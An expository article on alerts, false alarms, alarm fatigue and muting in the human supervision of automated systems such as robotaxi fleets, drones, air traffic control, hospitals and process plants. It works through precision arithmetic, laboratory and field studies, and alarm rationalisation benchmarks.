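# Interruptions, Alerts and Muting in the Supervision of Autonomous Systems

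## What alerts ask of a supervisor

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, follows its progress and steps in when it meets something it cannot handle. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as an arrangement in which an operator intermittently reads a computer's feedback and sends it commands, while the computer runs the vehicle, weapon or plant. A control-room operator at a refinery may supervise one process for a whole shift, while a person in a drone or robotaxi operations centre may be responsible for dozens of machines at once. Both watch the automation and intervene in it through a supervisory interface, which consists of screens, sounds and controls.

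One person can watch only a limited number of vehicles, even without steering them. In a simulation reported by Cummings and colleagues, operators' performance and grasp of the situation fell markedly when they directed 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight instead of 8 or 12. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. Robotaxi fleets have far more vehicles per person. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reported that the fleet had grown to 4,000 by October and that the company planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. Such ratios are possible because Waymo's agents answer requests from the driving software instead of watching the vehicles. The software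 can use or reject their advice.

*Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) describes how a centre of this kind could work. A vehicle that cannot resolve a situation sends a request. Software rates the request by urgency, vehicle type and other features and places it in a queue. The next suitable operator to come free gets a notification and looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras, then drives the vehicle remotely, gives it a command such as "bypass from left", or calls out a field team. The operator usually starts without knowing how the vehicle got into trouble. Almost everything the operator knows about the fleet here comes from messages, so the operator is unlikely to notice a vehicle that fails to send one.

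### Alerts and other messages

The terms for these messages are not settled. The US Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) lists documents from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, some of which use "alert" for any indication meant to get a pilot's attention and others only for signs that something is wrong. The narrower sense is the useful one for design, so an alert here is a signal that calls the operator's attention to a possible danger or fault. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which advises aircraft makers on cockpit design, adds that a condition the crew need not know about should not generate an alert. Process plants use the term "alarm" and set a stricter test. The industry standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, quoted in *When is an alarm not an alarm* by the consultancy exida, reserve the word for a condition "requiring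 a timely response". According to exida, much alarm overload comes from plants that ignore this test and use the alarm list to communicate everything the operator might need to know.

A notification is any message that the system pushes to the operator, including messages that need no action, such as a report that a vehicle has finished its round. An interruption is anything that makes the operator leave a task before finishing it. Alerts often interrupt the operator, as do telephone calls, but a quiet icon that the operator reads between tasks is not an interruption.

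An approval prompt asks the operator to allow or refuse one action before an automated system takes it, as when a software agent stops before deleting a set of files. It need not signal any danger. Military engineers have long called this arrangement management by consent, as opposed to management by exception, in which the machine goes ahead unless someone objects. The Patriot air-defence missile system can work either way. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to veto one. If the operator is busy elsewhere, the launch therefore goes ahead only in automatic mode. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks in 2003, and Cummings and colleagues report that problems in the automatic mode were the suspected cause.

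Alerts can waste a supervisor's attention in two ways. A false alert reports a danger that is absent, as when the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. A nuisance alert is correct but needs no action from this operator now, as when a vehicle reports a blocked lane that it is already steering around. The FAA defines these terms differently, which matters when comparing published counts. In its guidance, a false alert comes from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, and a nuisance alert comes from a system that works as designed but in circumstances where the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary. If a working detector is set too sensitively and reports a danger that is absent, that is a nuisance alert by the FAA's definition but a false alert by the one given first.

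Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, classify collision alarms in cars by whether the designer intended them, whether the driver can tell what triggered them, and whether they help. Their false alarms fail all three tests. Their "unnecessary" alarms fail only the last, because the driver can see the car ahead braking and doesn't need the warning. In their driving simulator, false alarms lowered trust but unnecessary ones did not, so a single total of unwanted alerts can hide a difference that matters to the person receiving them.

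### Four outcomes, and why most alerts are false

For any event, a human is either needed or not, and the detector either raises an alert or stays silent. The four possible outcomes are a hit (needed, alert), a miss (needed, silence), a false alert (not needed, alert) and a correct silence (not needed, silence). These terms describe what the detector does, not how the operator responds. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, recounts a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The vehicle had a human's attention, but that did not prevent the violation. A hit that the operator ignores ends the same way as a miss, so "missed danger" means a real danger that nobody acts on, either because no alert came or because nobody heeded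 it.

An invented example shows how the outcomes add up. One operator supervises 30 delivery vehicles through an eight-hour shift. Between them the vehicles meet 6,000 events, about one every five seconds, and 6 of these need a human. The detector catches 95% of the 6 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 5,994. On a data sheet those rates would look respectable. The expected results for one shift of the invented example are these:

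| | Human needed (6) | No human needed (5,994) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5.7 hits | 120 false alerts |
| Silence | 0.3 misses | 5,874 correct silences |

The operator gets about 126 alerts, roughly one every four minutes, and fewer than six of them are real. Alert precision, or positive predictive value in statistics, is the share of alerts that report a real danger. It can be calculated from the base rate (the share of events that need a human), the hit rate and the false alert rate.

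precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alert rate]

With the invented figures, precision is (0.001 × 0.95) ÷ [(0.001 × 0.95) + (0.999 × 0.02)], or about 4.5%. It is this low because harmless events are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a 2% false alert rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. A perfect hit rate would raise precision only to 4.8%. If 60 of the 6,000 events needed a human instead of 6, the same detector would reach 32%. At the original base rate, the false alert rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1% before half the alerts were real.

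Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) argued that warning systems in general often have low precision, even with a very sensitive detector and a very strict threshold, because dangerous conditions are so rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this argument to cars, where only a small proportion of alarms will precede a collision.

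Road data look better, but precision depends heavily on what the person counting accepts as a real danger. Lees and Lee cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system switched on. The system gave about one warning per 100 miles, and 0.45 false alarms over the same distance, so more than half the warnings were counted as sound. That amounts to some 270 sound warnings, and 66 drivers can hardly have been about to crash 270 times. Anyone quoting a precision figure should state the criterion used.

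In the invented shift, silence is far more trustworthy than the alerts. The detector misses about one event every three shifts and is correctly silent nearly 6,000 times in each. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to such a system: compliance, which is how readily the operator acts when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is how far the operator takes silence to mean that all is well. In principle, compliance should follow precision, and reliance should follow the share of silences that are correct, so a rational operator of the 30 vehicles would doubt each alert and relax between them. Experiments have found that the two responses are less independent in practice. High reliance also carries a risk, because an operator who rightly trusts the silence is not looking when the rare miss occurs.

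### Three routes to error

An alert scheme can lead to a missed danger or a botched task in three ways, and fixing one can make another worse.

The operator may discount the alerts. After some twenty false alerts for each real one, the operator can reasonably assume that the next is probably false, but will be wrong when the alert is real. Getty and colleagues observe that operators facing low precision often respond slowly or not at all. The FAA warns in its guidance that crews who receive false or nuisance alerts may ignore a real one. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts needing no action.

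The operator may also lose track of another task. Colcombe notes in a dissertation on automated alerting that automation lets people handle more tasks at once but has also introduced interruptions into those tasks. A true alert interrupts work as much as a false one. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they could take over control. That figure excludes the time needed to return to the secondary task afterwards. If each of the 126 alerts in the invented eight-hour shift took 27 seconds to switch to, the operator would spend nearly an hour changing focus.

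An alert may also never reach the operator, because the detector missed the event or the designers provided no signal for it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and drained coolant from the reactor. Nothing in the control room indicated this, though hundreds of other alarms and warnings went off within a short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the overwhelmed operators settled on wrong explanations and ignored evidence against them, and the core partly melted.

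People also block alerts on purpose. Muting is any setting that stops an alert from reaching the operator, temporarily or permanently. In shelving, the operator mutes one named alert for a limited time, after which it returns. Inhibition is muting configured into the system for particular places, phases or conditions. The FAA's term "alert inhibit" is broader and includes manual suppression. A focused mode mutes all but selected alerts while the operator does one task. Acknowledging an alert is milder than muting it. The US rule for airliners, as reproduced in FAA (2022), requires that crews be able to acknowledge and suppress each attention-getting cue of a warning or caution, unless the cue has to be continuous. A pilot who stops a chime this way has not muted the alert as long as its message stays on the display.

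Muting eases the first two problems, because fewer alerts mean less to discount and fewer interrupted tasks, but it worsens the third. If a team muted half the alerts in the invented shift at random, it would halve the interruptions, leave precision at 4.5%, and lose the alerts for about three of the six real dangers. Any benefit therefore depends on which alerts the team mutes, and choosing them well takes rules and evidence.

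### Why the evidence comes from older fields

Most research on these problems comes from cockpits, air traffic control, process plants, hospitals and cars, where people have supervised automation for decades and investigators and regulators have recorded what went wrong. There is little public data on remote fleets. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote operators step in, and all seven refused to disclose it. The office also found no federal standards for the work. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate a base rate or a precision for any real fleet. Research on the interfaces is also new. Tener and Lanir tested theirs with 14 experienced teleoperators, using a prototype built from three simulated road scenarios.

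The arithmetic of rare dangers applies in any field because it depends only on the rates, but findings about people carry over less reliably. A pilot trains on one type of aircraft, follows the flight from the start and is aboard if something goes wrong, while a remote operator joins an unfamiliar scene and may be looking at a different vehicle a few minutes later. A cockpit alert usually indicates a measured condition, such as an overheating engine, whereas a robotaxi's request indicates that the software cannot proceed or is unsure how to. A miss then means that the vehicle drives on when it should have stopped for help.

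## How operators respond to alerts that are often wrong

Most laboratory studies of unreliable alerts use the same design. A volunteer works on a task that needs constant attention, such as holding a drifting dot in place with a joystick, while an automated aid monitors something else for faults and raises an alert when it detects one. The experimenters set how often the aid misses faults and how often it raises false alarms. They measure how often and how quickly the volunteer responds to alerts, and how well the volunteer performs the main task.

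### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how 138 undergraduates responded to alarms when 25%, 50% or 75% of them were true, depending on the condition. The alarms had three levels of urgency, marked by colour and by sounds from aircraft cockpits. About 90% of the students answered roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either every alarm or none.

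Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and a student answers 25 of the 100 at random. The student will catch about six of the true ones and miss about nineteen. Answering all 100 catches every true alarm but wastes 75 responses, which is the better result whenever a miss is more than three times as bad as a wasted response. In the invented delivery fleet, where 4.5% of alerts were real, a miss would have to be more than about 21 times as bad. An injury is far worse than 21 needless glances at a camera, so an operator there should still answer every alert if there is time. Answering only some makes sense when the operator can pick out the alerts that are more likely to be real, for instance by their urgency or by checking the instruments.

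### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

An aid can also fail to alert the operator to a problem. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared how such misses and false alarms affected 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge. The gauge was hard to read, and its safe range changed every 30 seconds. In half of the 80 trials, the value left that range and the student had to press a key.

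One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid, a synthesised voice that spoke at every failure. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials and erred in only one direction, and the experimenters told the students which direction. In the results below, d′ measures how well people distinguished failures from normal readings, where higher is better and zero means guessing.

| Group | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right | d′ | Mean response to a failure |
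|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect aid | 100% | 100% | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Aid prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The aid prone to false alarms made its users slower and less accurate than people with no aid. They agreed with 93% of its true alerts but hesitated over them, probably because they checked the gauge before pressing the key. Even so, they accepted 35% of its false alarms. Users of the miss-prone aid accepted only 5% of its misses. They knew it would miss failures, so they kept reading the gauge themselves, and when it did give an alert, they responded as fast as people with the perfect aid.

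More surprisingly, false alarms also appeared to reduce reliance, the operator's trust that no alert means no failure. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alert. Users of the aid prone to false alarms had no reason to look at the gauge then, because their aid never missed a failure. Yet their average tracking error was 243, against 131 or less in both the unaided group and the group with the perfect aid. These students did not judge alerts and silence separately, as Meyer's distinction implies a rational operator would.

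Users of the miss-prone aid had an average tracking error of 182. With seven or eight people in each group, the difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance, so the evidence that false alarms do more harm comes mainly from the gauge task.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already found signs of the same overlap in eye movements. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, they tracked where people looked while flying simulated drones with aids that were 60% reliable. Misses drew people's gaze away from ground surveillance, and false alarms made them slower to look towards an alert. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study also drew attention to the raw instrument readings and away from other tasks.

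To explain why false alarms make people trust an aid less even when it is silent, Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but can overlook a miss, so false alarms may persuade them that the whole aid is bad. The alerts may also be disruptive in themselves. Over 80 trials, the aid prone to false alarms gave 72 spoken alerts and the miss-prone aid gave 8, so the two groups differed in the number of interruptions as well as in the kind of error. The question was still open when *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) compared the two kinds of aid, using 68 people who monitored drones in a simulated collision-avoidance task. The experiment aimed to find out whether the asymmetry comes from how noticeable the errors are or from trust in the system.

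Other results suggest that false alarms are not always the worse error. In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but they did better on their concurrent task, probably because such an alert also misses less and they could leave the traffic to it. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) also gives reasons why false alarms may not be worse than misses. In one of its experiments, 33 people judged a person detector for trains that was perfect, missed people, or both missed people and raised false alarms. However, judging a detector is easier than working with one for a shift, and the harm in Dixon's experiment came from doing the work.

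### The point at which an aid stops helping

In a synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that people do better without an aid if its reliability (the share of cases in which it is right) is below about 0.7. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold near 0.75 and note that people keep using aids that fall below it. Dixon's two aids, both with a reliability of 0.6, fit these estimates. Users of one did clearly worse on the gauge task than unaided students, and users of the other did not do measurably better.

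The figure does not apply to a fleet, because reliability in this sense depends on how common failures are. In Dixon's experiment half the trials contained a failure, so an aid that guessed at random would have scored 0.5. The detector in the invented fleet correctly classifies 98% of the 6,000 events in a shift, although 95% of its alerts are false. A detector that never raised an alert would correctly classify 99.9% of them and would be useless. A buyer told that a monitoring system is "98% reliable" should therefore ask what share of its alerts are real and what share of real dangers it misses.

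Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance*, found that the effect of automation failures on drone operators depended on the combination of frequency and intensity. They warn against generalising from the mere fact that a system fails. Operators who trusted the automation more also perceived less workload when it failed.

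### Hospital nurses and the "cry wolf" effect

The cry-wolf effect is the idea that false alerts make people slow to answer true ones. Laboratory volunteers show it readily, but they first saw the alerting aid only an hour earlier and nobody gets hurt if they respond late, so hospitals are a harder test.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. The patients' monitors, which track signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen, produced 5,070 alarms. The researchers counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly reported the patient's state and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 13% of the alarms for clinical conditions were actionable, compared with 1% on the general ward.

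In intensive care, 76% of the alarms correctly reported the patient's state, so most of the needless ones were nuisance alerts, which are accurate but don't require action. On the ward, only 39% were correct, and most of the needless ones were false.

The researchers then timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through a window after a potentially critical alarm. They grouped the times by the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the observed median in minutes, with the estimate from their statistical model in brackets.

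| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 (2.8) | 9.8 (7.7) |
| 30–79 | 6.3 (5.3) | 11.6 (11.5) |
| 80 or more | 16.0 (8.5) | 8.3 (15.6) |

In intensive care, the delay grew steadily. On the ward, the median delay fell in the busiest group, but the increase came from the slowest responses. The time within which nurses had answered 90% of alarms rose from 25 minutes to 64. The busiest groups contained only 27 and 58 alarms. More seriously, the sample was too small to adjust for workload or differences between patients. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may respond slowly because of the alarms or because the nurse is also caring for another sick child.

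A larger study by Bonafide's group made that adjustment, and the effect of recent alarms disappeared. The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. The adjusted median response took 10.4 minutes, but the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to it. Other circumstances did:

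| Circumstance | Median response when it applied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse had a single patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two patients |
| Nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with a year or more |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if they had not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

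The researchers suggest that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life. Most of the table fits this explanation. A nurse can expect a relative at the bedside to call for help, and a child who needed treatment earlier is more likely to need it again. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own account, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. If so, the long delays were mostly for alarms that could wait. But that average comes from at most 50 alarms, too few to show how often a nurse might be late for a rare emergency.

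Nurses in their first year responded to alarms twice as fast as their colleagues, which could mean that the others had learned to judge alarms better or that years of needless alarms had made them less responsive. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers distinguishing chronic alarm fatigue from the short-term kind. A count of alarms over two hours can detect only the short-term kind.

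### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five US centres and judged 47% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts, respond to them later, or let aircraft get too close more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry wolf effect, in which false alerts lead people to neglect true ones, "appeared to be absent". Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

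That last finding explains the test's result but also weakens the test. A controller who has already turned an aircraft is not complying with the alert, so the radar tracks cannot show how controllers respond when the alert is their only sign of danger. The comparison also covers only five centres, and differences in staffing or traffic between them could hide a modest effect.

Other counts of needless alerts in air traffic control are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en route centres and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. This method could count an alert about a real danger as a nuisance if controllers ignored it, so the figures are weak evidence that ignoring alerts is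 harmless.

The worst case covered here is West African upper airspace, where experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and classified 313 as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The alerts came roughly once a day, far too rarely to overwhelm anybody, so a controller who stopped heeding them would be doing so because they were almost always false.

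### Discounting, habituation and overload

The phrase "alert fatigue" covers at least three processes. An operator may reasonably discount a signal that is usually wrong. An operator may also habituate, which means responding less and less to a repeated stimulus whatever its meaning, as people stop hearing a ticking clock. Or the operator may have more to do than time allows. All three slow responses, but they call for different remedies.

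| Process | What makes it worse | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | A lower share of real alerts | Better precision, once operators have learned of it |
| Habituation | More repetitions of the same signal, even if every one is true | A rest or a changed signal |
| Overload | More work of any kind | Fewer tasks or more staff, at the same precision |

An experiment could separate discounting, habituation and overload by varying the number of alerts and their precision independently. Two groups might get 10 and 40 alerts an hour, half of them real, and two more groups might get the same numbers with only one in ten real. A drop in responses caused by discounting would depend on the precision, while one caused by habituation or overload would depend on the number of alerts. Changing the alert sound halfway through could then distinguish the last two, because it would help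 habituated operators but not overloaded ones. Dixon's experiment cannot separate the explanations, because the group with the least trustworthy alerts also heard nine times as many as the miss-prone group.

Discounting and overload explain the existing evidence better than short-term habituation does. Students who match their response rate to the share of true alarms are paying attention to what the alarms mean, even if they use that knowledge badly. Nurses came quickly for lethal rhythms and for patients who had needed help before, which would not be expected if they had become generally dulled to the noise. Their speed also did not depend on how many needless alarms they had just heard. Nurses with several patients responded much more slowly than nurses with one, which suggests overload. The hospital also reported that response times lengthened slightly with each hour of a shift, which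 could reflect tiredness or habituation.

In computer security, overload is hard to separate from poor precision because poor precision produces it. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the company Vectra AI in which security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false. On those figures, a team handles about 1,480 alerts a day and only about 760 of the 4,484 are real, so it would have time for every real alert if it could tell which ones were real.

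Conklin and colleagues also describe submarine crews whose security display shows alerts that never clear because the faults causing them came with the installed system. They argue that a crew member who learns to ignore the display is drawing a reasonable conclusion from its history, but will be badly wrong when a real intrusion occurs. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiment. It cites the 2015 hospital study for the claim that needless alarms slow people down, but not the larger study that failed to find the effect.

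### Whether the operator can check

What nurses and controllers can see helps explain the differences between them. A controller can judge a conflict alert by glancing at both aircraft on the radar screen. The nurses in the 2015 study often learned of an alarm from a text message that gave only a room number and the word "monitor", and they had to walk down the corridor to check it. An operator can check every alert if each check takes a second or two, but has to guess which alerts deserve checking if it takes several minutes.

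The alerts also differed in precision. About half the conflict alerts in the five centres were true, while only one in a hundred alarms on the ward was actionable, so the controllers had less reason to doubt each alert. Some false conflict alerts may also have been easy to excuse, because the aircraft really were converging. Lees and Lee found that drivers kept their trust in a warning when they could see what had triggered it. No study has varied precision and ease of checking separately among working professionals, so it is not known which matters more.

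Operators need evidence that is easy to interpret as well as visible. The students in Dixon's experiment could see the gauge throughout, but reading it required mental arithmetic, and their checks were slow and often wrong. Earlier drone experiments by the same group used gauges with plain red and green zones and found weaker signs of harm from false alarms, although they were also less able to detect such harm.

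A remote vehicle operator falls between the nurse and the controller in how easily they can check an alert. They can open the vehicle's cameras with a click, but the scene is unfamiliar. If the results from hospitals and radar rooms carry over, operators will respond faster and better to alerts that arrive with evidence, such as the last few seconds of video with the suspected hazard marked. Public tests of this on working fleets are lacking.

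Drone search systems already depend on such checks. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator describes a mission in one sentence, and software plans routes for up to five drones and reports camera frames that seem to show an incident. A typical mission produced 37 of these frames. Median precision ranged from 0.95 for an oil spill to 0.57 for a wildfire. At 0.57, about 16 of 37 frames would show no fire. This precision is almost the same as that of Dixon's worst aid. A photograph of a hillside is probably easier to judge than Dixon's gauge, but the study did not test operators and presents all its claims about them as hypotheses.

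### Relying on silence

A good alert system creates the opposite problem, which is that operators rely too much on its silence. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes operators' apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes, such as when an operator fails to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. Researchers often call this complacency, a word that suggests laziness even when the reliance is reasonable. In the invented fleet, almost every silence is correct, so relying on silence is as reasonable as doubting the alerts.

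People can avoid the error when they expect misses, as users of Dixon's miss-prone aid did. They caught nearly all the misses because they knew the aid overlooked most failures, but their tracking suffered as a result. An operator whose aid misses one event every three shifts doesn't learn to expect misses, and may work with it for weeks before the first one that matters. Conklin and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that complacency grows when people have several tasks and when the automation's reliability stays constant. Both conditions are usually present when someone supervises a fleet.

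Reducing false alerts can therefore make operators less watchful. In Dixon's experiment, false alarms kept people looking at the gauge even when the aid was silent, which hurt their performance on the other task. With fewer false alarms, operators should answer alerts faster, but they will probably look less between them. If designers reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, it will miss more dangers while operators are looking for them less. Conklin and colleagues propose regularly sending operators a sample of cases the software has already handled, to keep them in practice, but they have not tested this.

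Operators can also misread the absence of an alert. *UAV-SwarmAgent* failed to report the incident in 11 of its missions. In six of them, a drone flew over the incident but the software did not recognise it. In the other five, no drone went there because the planning software had placed no waypoint nearby. On a screen that displays only reported frames, all 11 missions would look like searches of an area with no incident. A map of the ground covered would show the operator which areas the drones had searched and which they had never visited, and would have exposed the five planning failures without adding any alerts.

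## Counting alerts and removing those that need no action

Process plants remove needless alarms through a routine called alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews each alarm against agreed rules, decides whether it should exist and records why. Dunn and Sands, who both chair the committee behind the ISA-18.2 standard, write in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that such reviews often remove half of a plant's alarms. They insist that the goal is a set of alarms that each require the operator to act, rather than removal itself.

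The routine needs little change for a fleet of vehicles or a group of software agents. A team logs and counts its alerts, finds the sources that produce the most, checks whether each alert needs action, and changes or removes those that don't.

### Logging and counting

The log should cover a period long enough to include bad weather, busy evenings and quiet mornings. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, asked for at least three months of data per console in the first phase of their survey of refineries and chemical plants. Each entry should record the alert's time, source and type, the operator who received it and what that operator did next. The log should also include muted alerts, because operators have probably already muted the most troublesome ones.

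The team then works out the average number of alerts per operator per hour and the number in the worst ten minutes, because the average doesn't show how unevenly alerts arrive. The invented delivery fleet produced 126 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or about 16 an hour. If 60 of them arrived within ten minutes, when fog came down, the operator would have had one every ten seconds during the fog and about eight an hour for the rest of the shift.

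Both counts are per operator because human attention is the limit. If a company gives each operator 40 vehicles instead of 30, the load rises by a third even though no vehicle has become less reliable. Dunn and Sands ask readers not to add an alarm for a high alarm rate.

A few sources, which engineers call "bad actors", usually account for much of the load. Many are chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit. Dunn and Sands cite reports of more than 100,000 chattering alarms in a day. They remark that an operator who acknowledges an alarm with his or her back to the console is probably dealing with one of these. Other alarms stay on, and plants call them stale after more than 24 hours. The oldest reported case had lasted 13 years. In one survey, about 30% of stale alarms concerned equipment that was idle because nobody needed it, such as a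 pump that staff had switched off on purpose. Repeated alerts that a parked delivery vehicle isn't moving would be the same mistake.

For a system already running, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body of chemical engineers, recommends starting with the bad actors, because fixing them greatly reduces the number of alarms for little work. If the counts are still too high, the team should review the full list, which takes far more staff time. The team should go straight to a full review if too many alarms have the highest priority, since correcting priorities one at a time can make the whole scheme less consistent.

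### Questioning each alert

For every alert, the reviewers need to know what the operator must do beyond being aware of it, by when they must do it, and what happens if nobody acts. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), similarly says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and should come early enough for the operator to complete that response before conditions get worse.

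Reviewers can easily overstate the consequences of ignoring an alert, because almost any fault can lead to disaster if enough else goes wrong. Dunn and Sands recommend comparing the outcomes with and without an operator response, assuming the other safeguards work. If a tank has an automatic cut-off, the result of ignoring its high-level alarm is a tripped cut-off, not an overflow. Similarly, ignoring a low-battery alert from a vehicle that can park itself leads to a stranded vehicle rather than a crash.

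That assumption is safer for a tested cut-off than for driving software. Software that misinterprets a junction may also choose an unsafe place to stop, so the error that made the alert necessary can also make the safeguard fail. Dunn and Sands require specific alarms that identify failed safeguards, and a fleet audit should keep any such alert, however rarely it sounds.

An alert without three good answers can go in one of four ways:

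| What the reviewers find | Change | Example from a delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs to act | Delete the alert and keep the log entry | A vehicle has resumed its route |
| Several alerts share one cause and one response | Merge them | A network fault cuts off twelve vehicles |
| The condition usually clears before anyone could act | Delay the alert | Low sun blinds a camera for two seconds |
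| Someone else must act, or there is no hurry | Redirect it to another person or list | A tyre is wearing thin |

A merged alert still has to show which vehicles remain affected. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, lists knowing when the situation has returned to normal as one of an operator's needs.

*Alarm Management* (2022), from the US National Institutes of Health, names deadbands, filters and delays as the main tools for reducing chattering alarms. A deadband keeps an alarm on until the reading has moved back past the limit by a set margin, so a reading that hovers at the limit raises one alarm instead of many. An off-delay keeps the alarm on for a set time after the reading returns to normal. Neither method delays the first warning. According to Dunn and Sands, a deadband of 1% or an off-delay of five seconds greatly reduces chattering, and an off-delay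 of 60 seconds turns a burst into a single alarm.

An on-delay holds the alarm back until the condition has lasted for some time. A five-second delay may not matter for a tank that takes an hour to fill, but a vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time. On-delays therefore suit alarms for a fleet's slow conditions, such as battery charge or a weak data link, much better than they suit alarms for obstacles.

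The team can test the changes on its existing log before making them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking the past month or year of alarms and working out how that record would have looked with the new settings. A fleet team should also mark every event in the log that needed a human, and check that each would still have produced an alert in time. The log does not include dangers for which no alert existed, so the team has to look for those in incident reports and complaints from the public.

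### The benchmarks and where they came from

Process plants judge their counts against published figures. The best known come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, which issued them in 1999. The US standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 use similar ones. The IChemE Safety Centre combines the three sources as follows, with all rates counted per operator console:

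| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Stale alarms | Fewer than 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The operator of the invented fleet gets 126 alerts a shift, an average of 2.6 every ten minutes, which is poor on this scale even without the fog.

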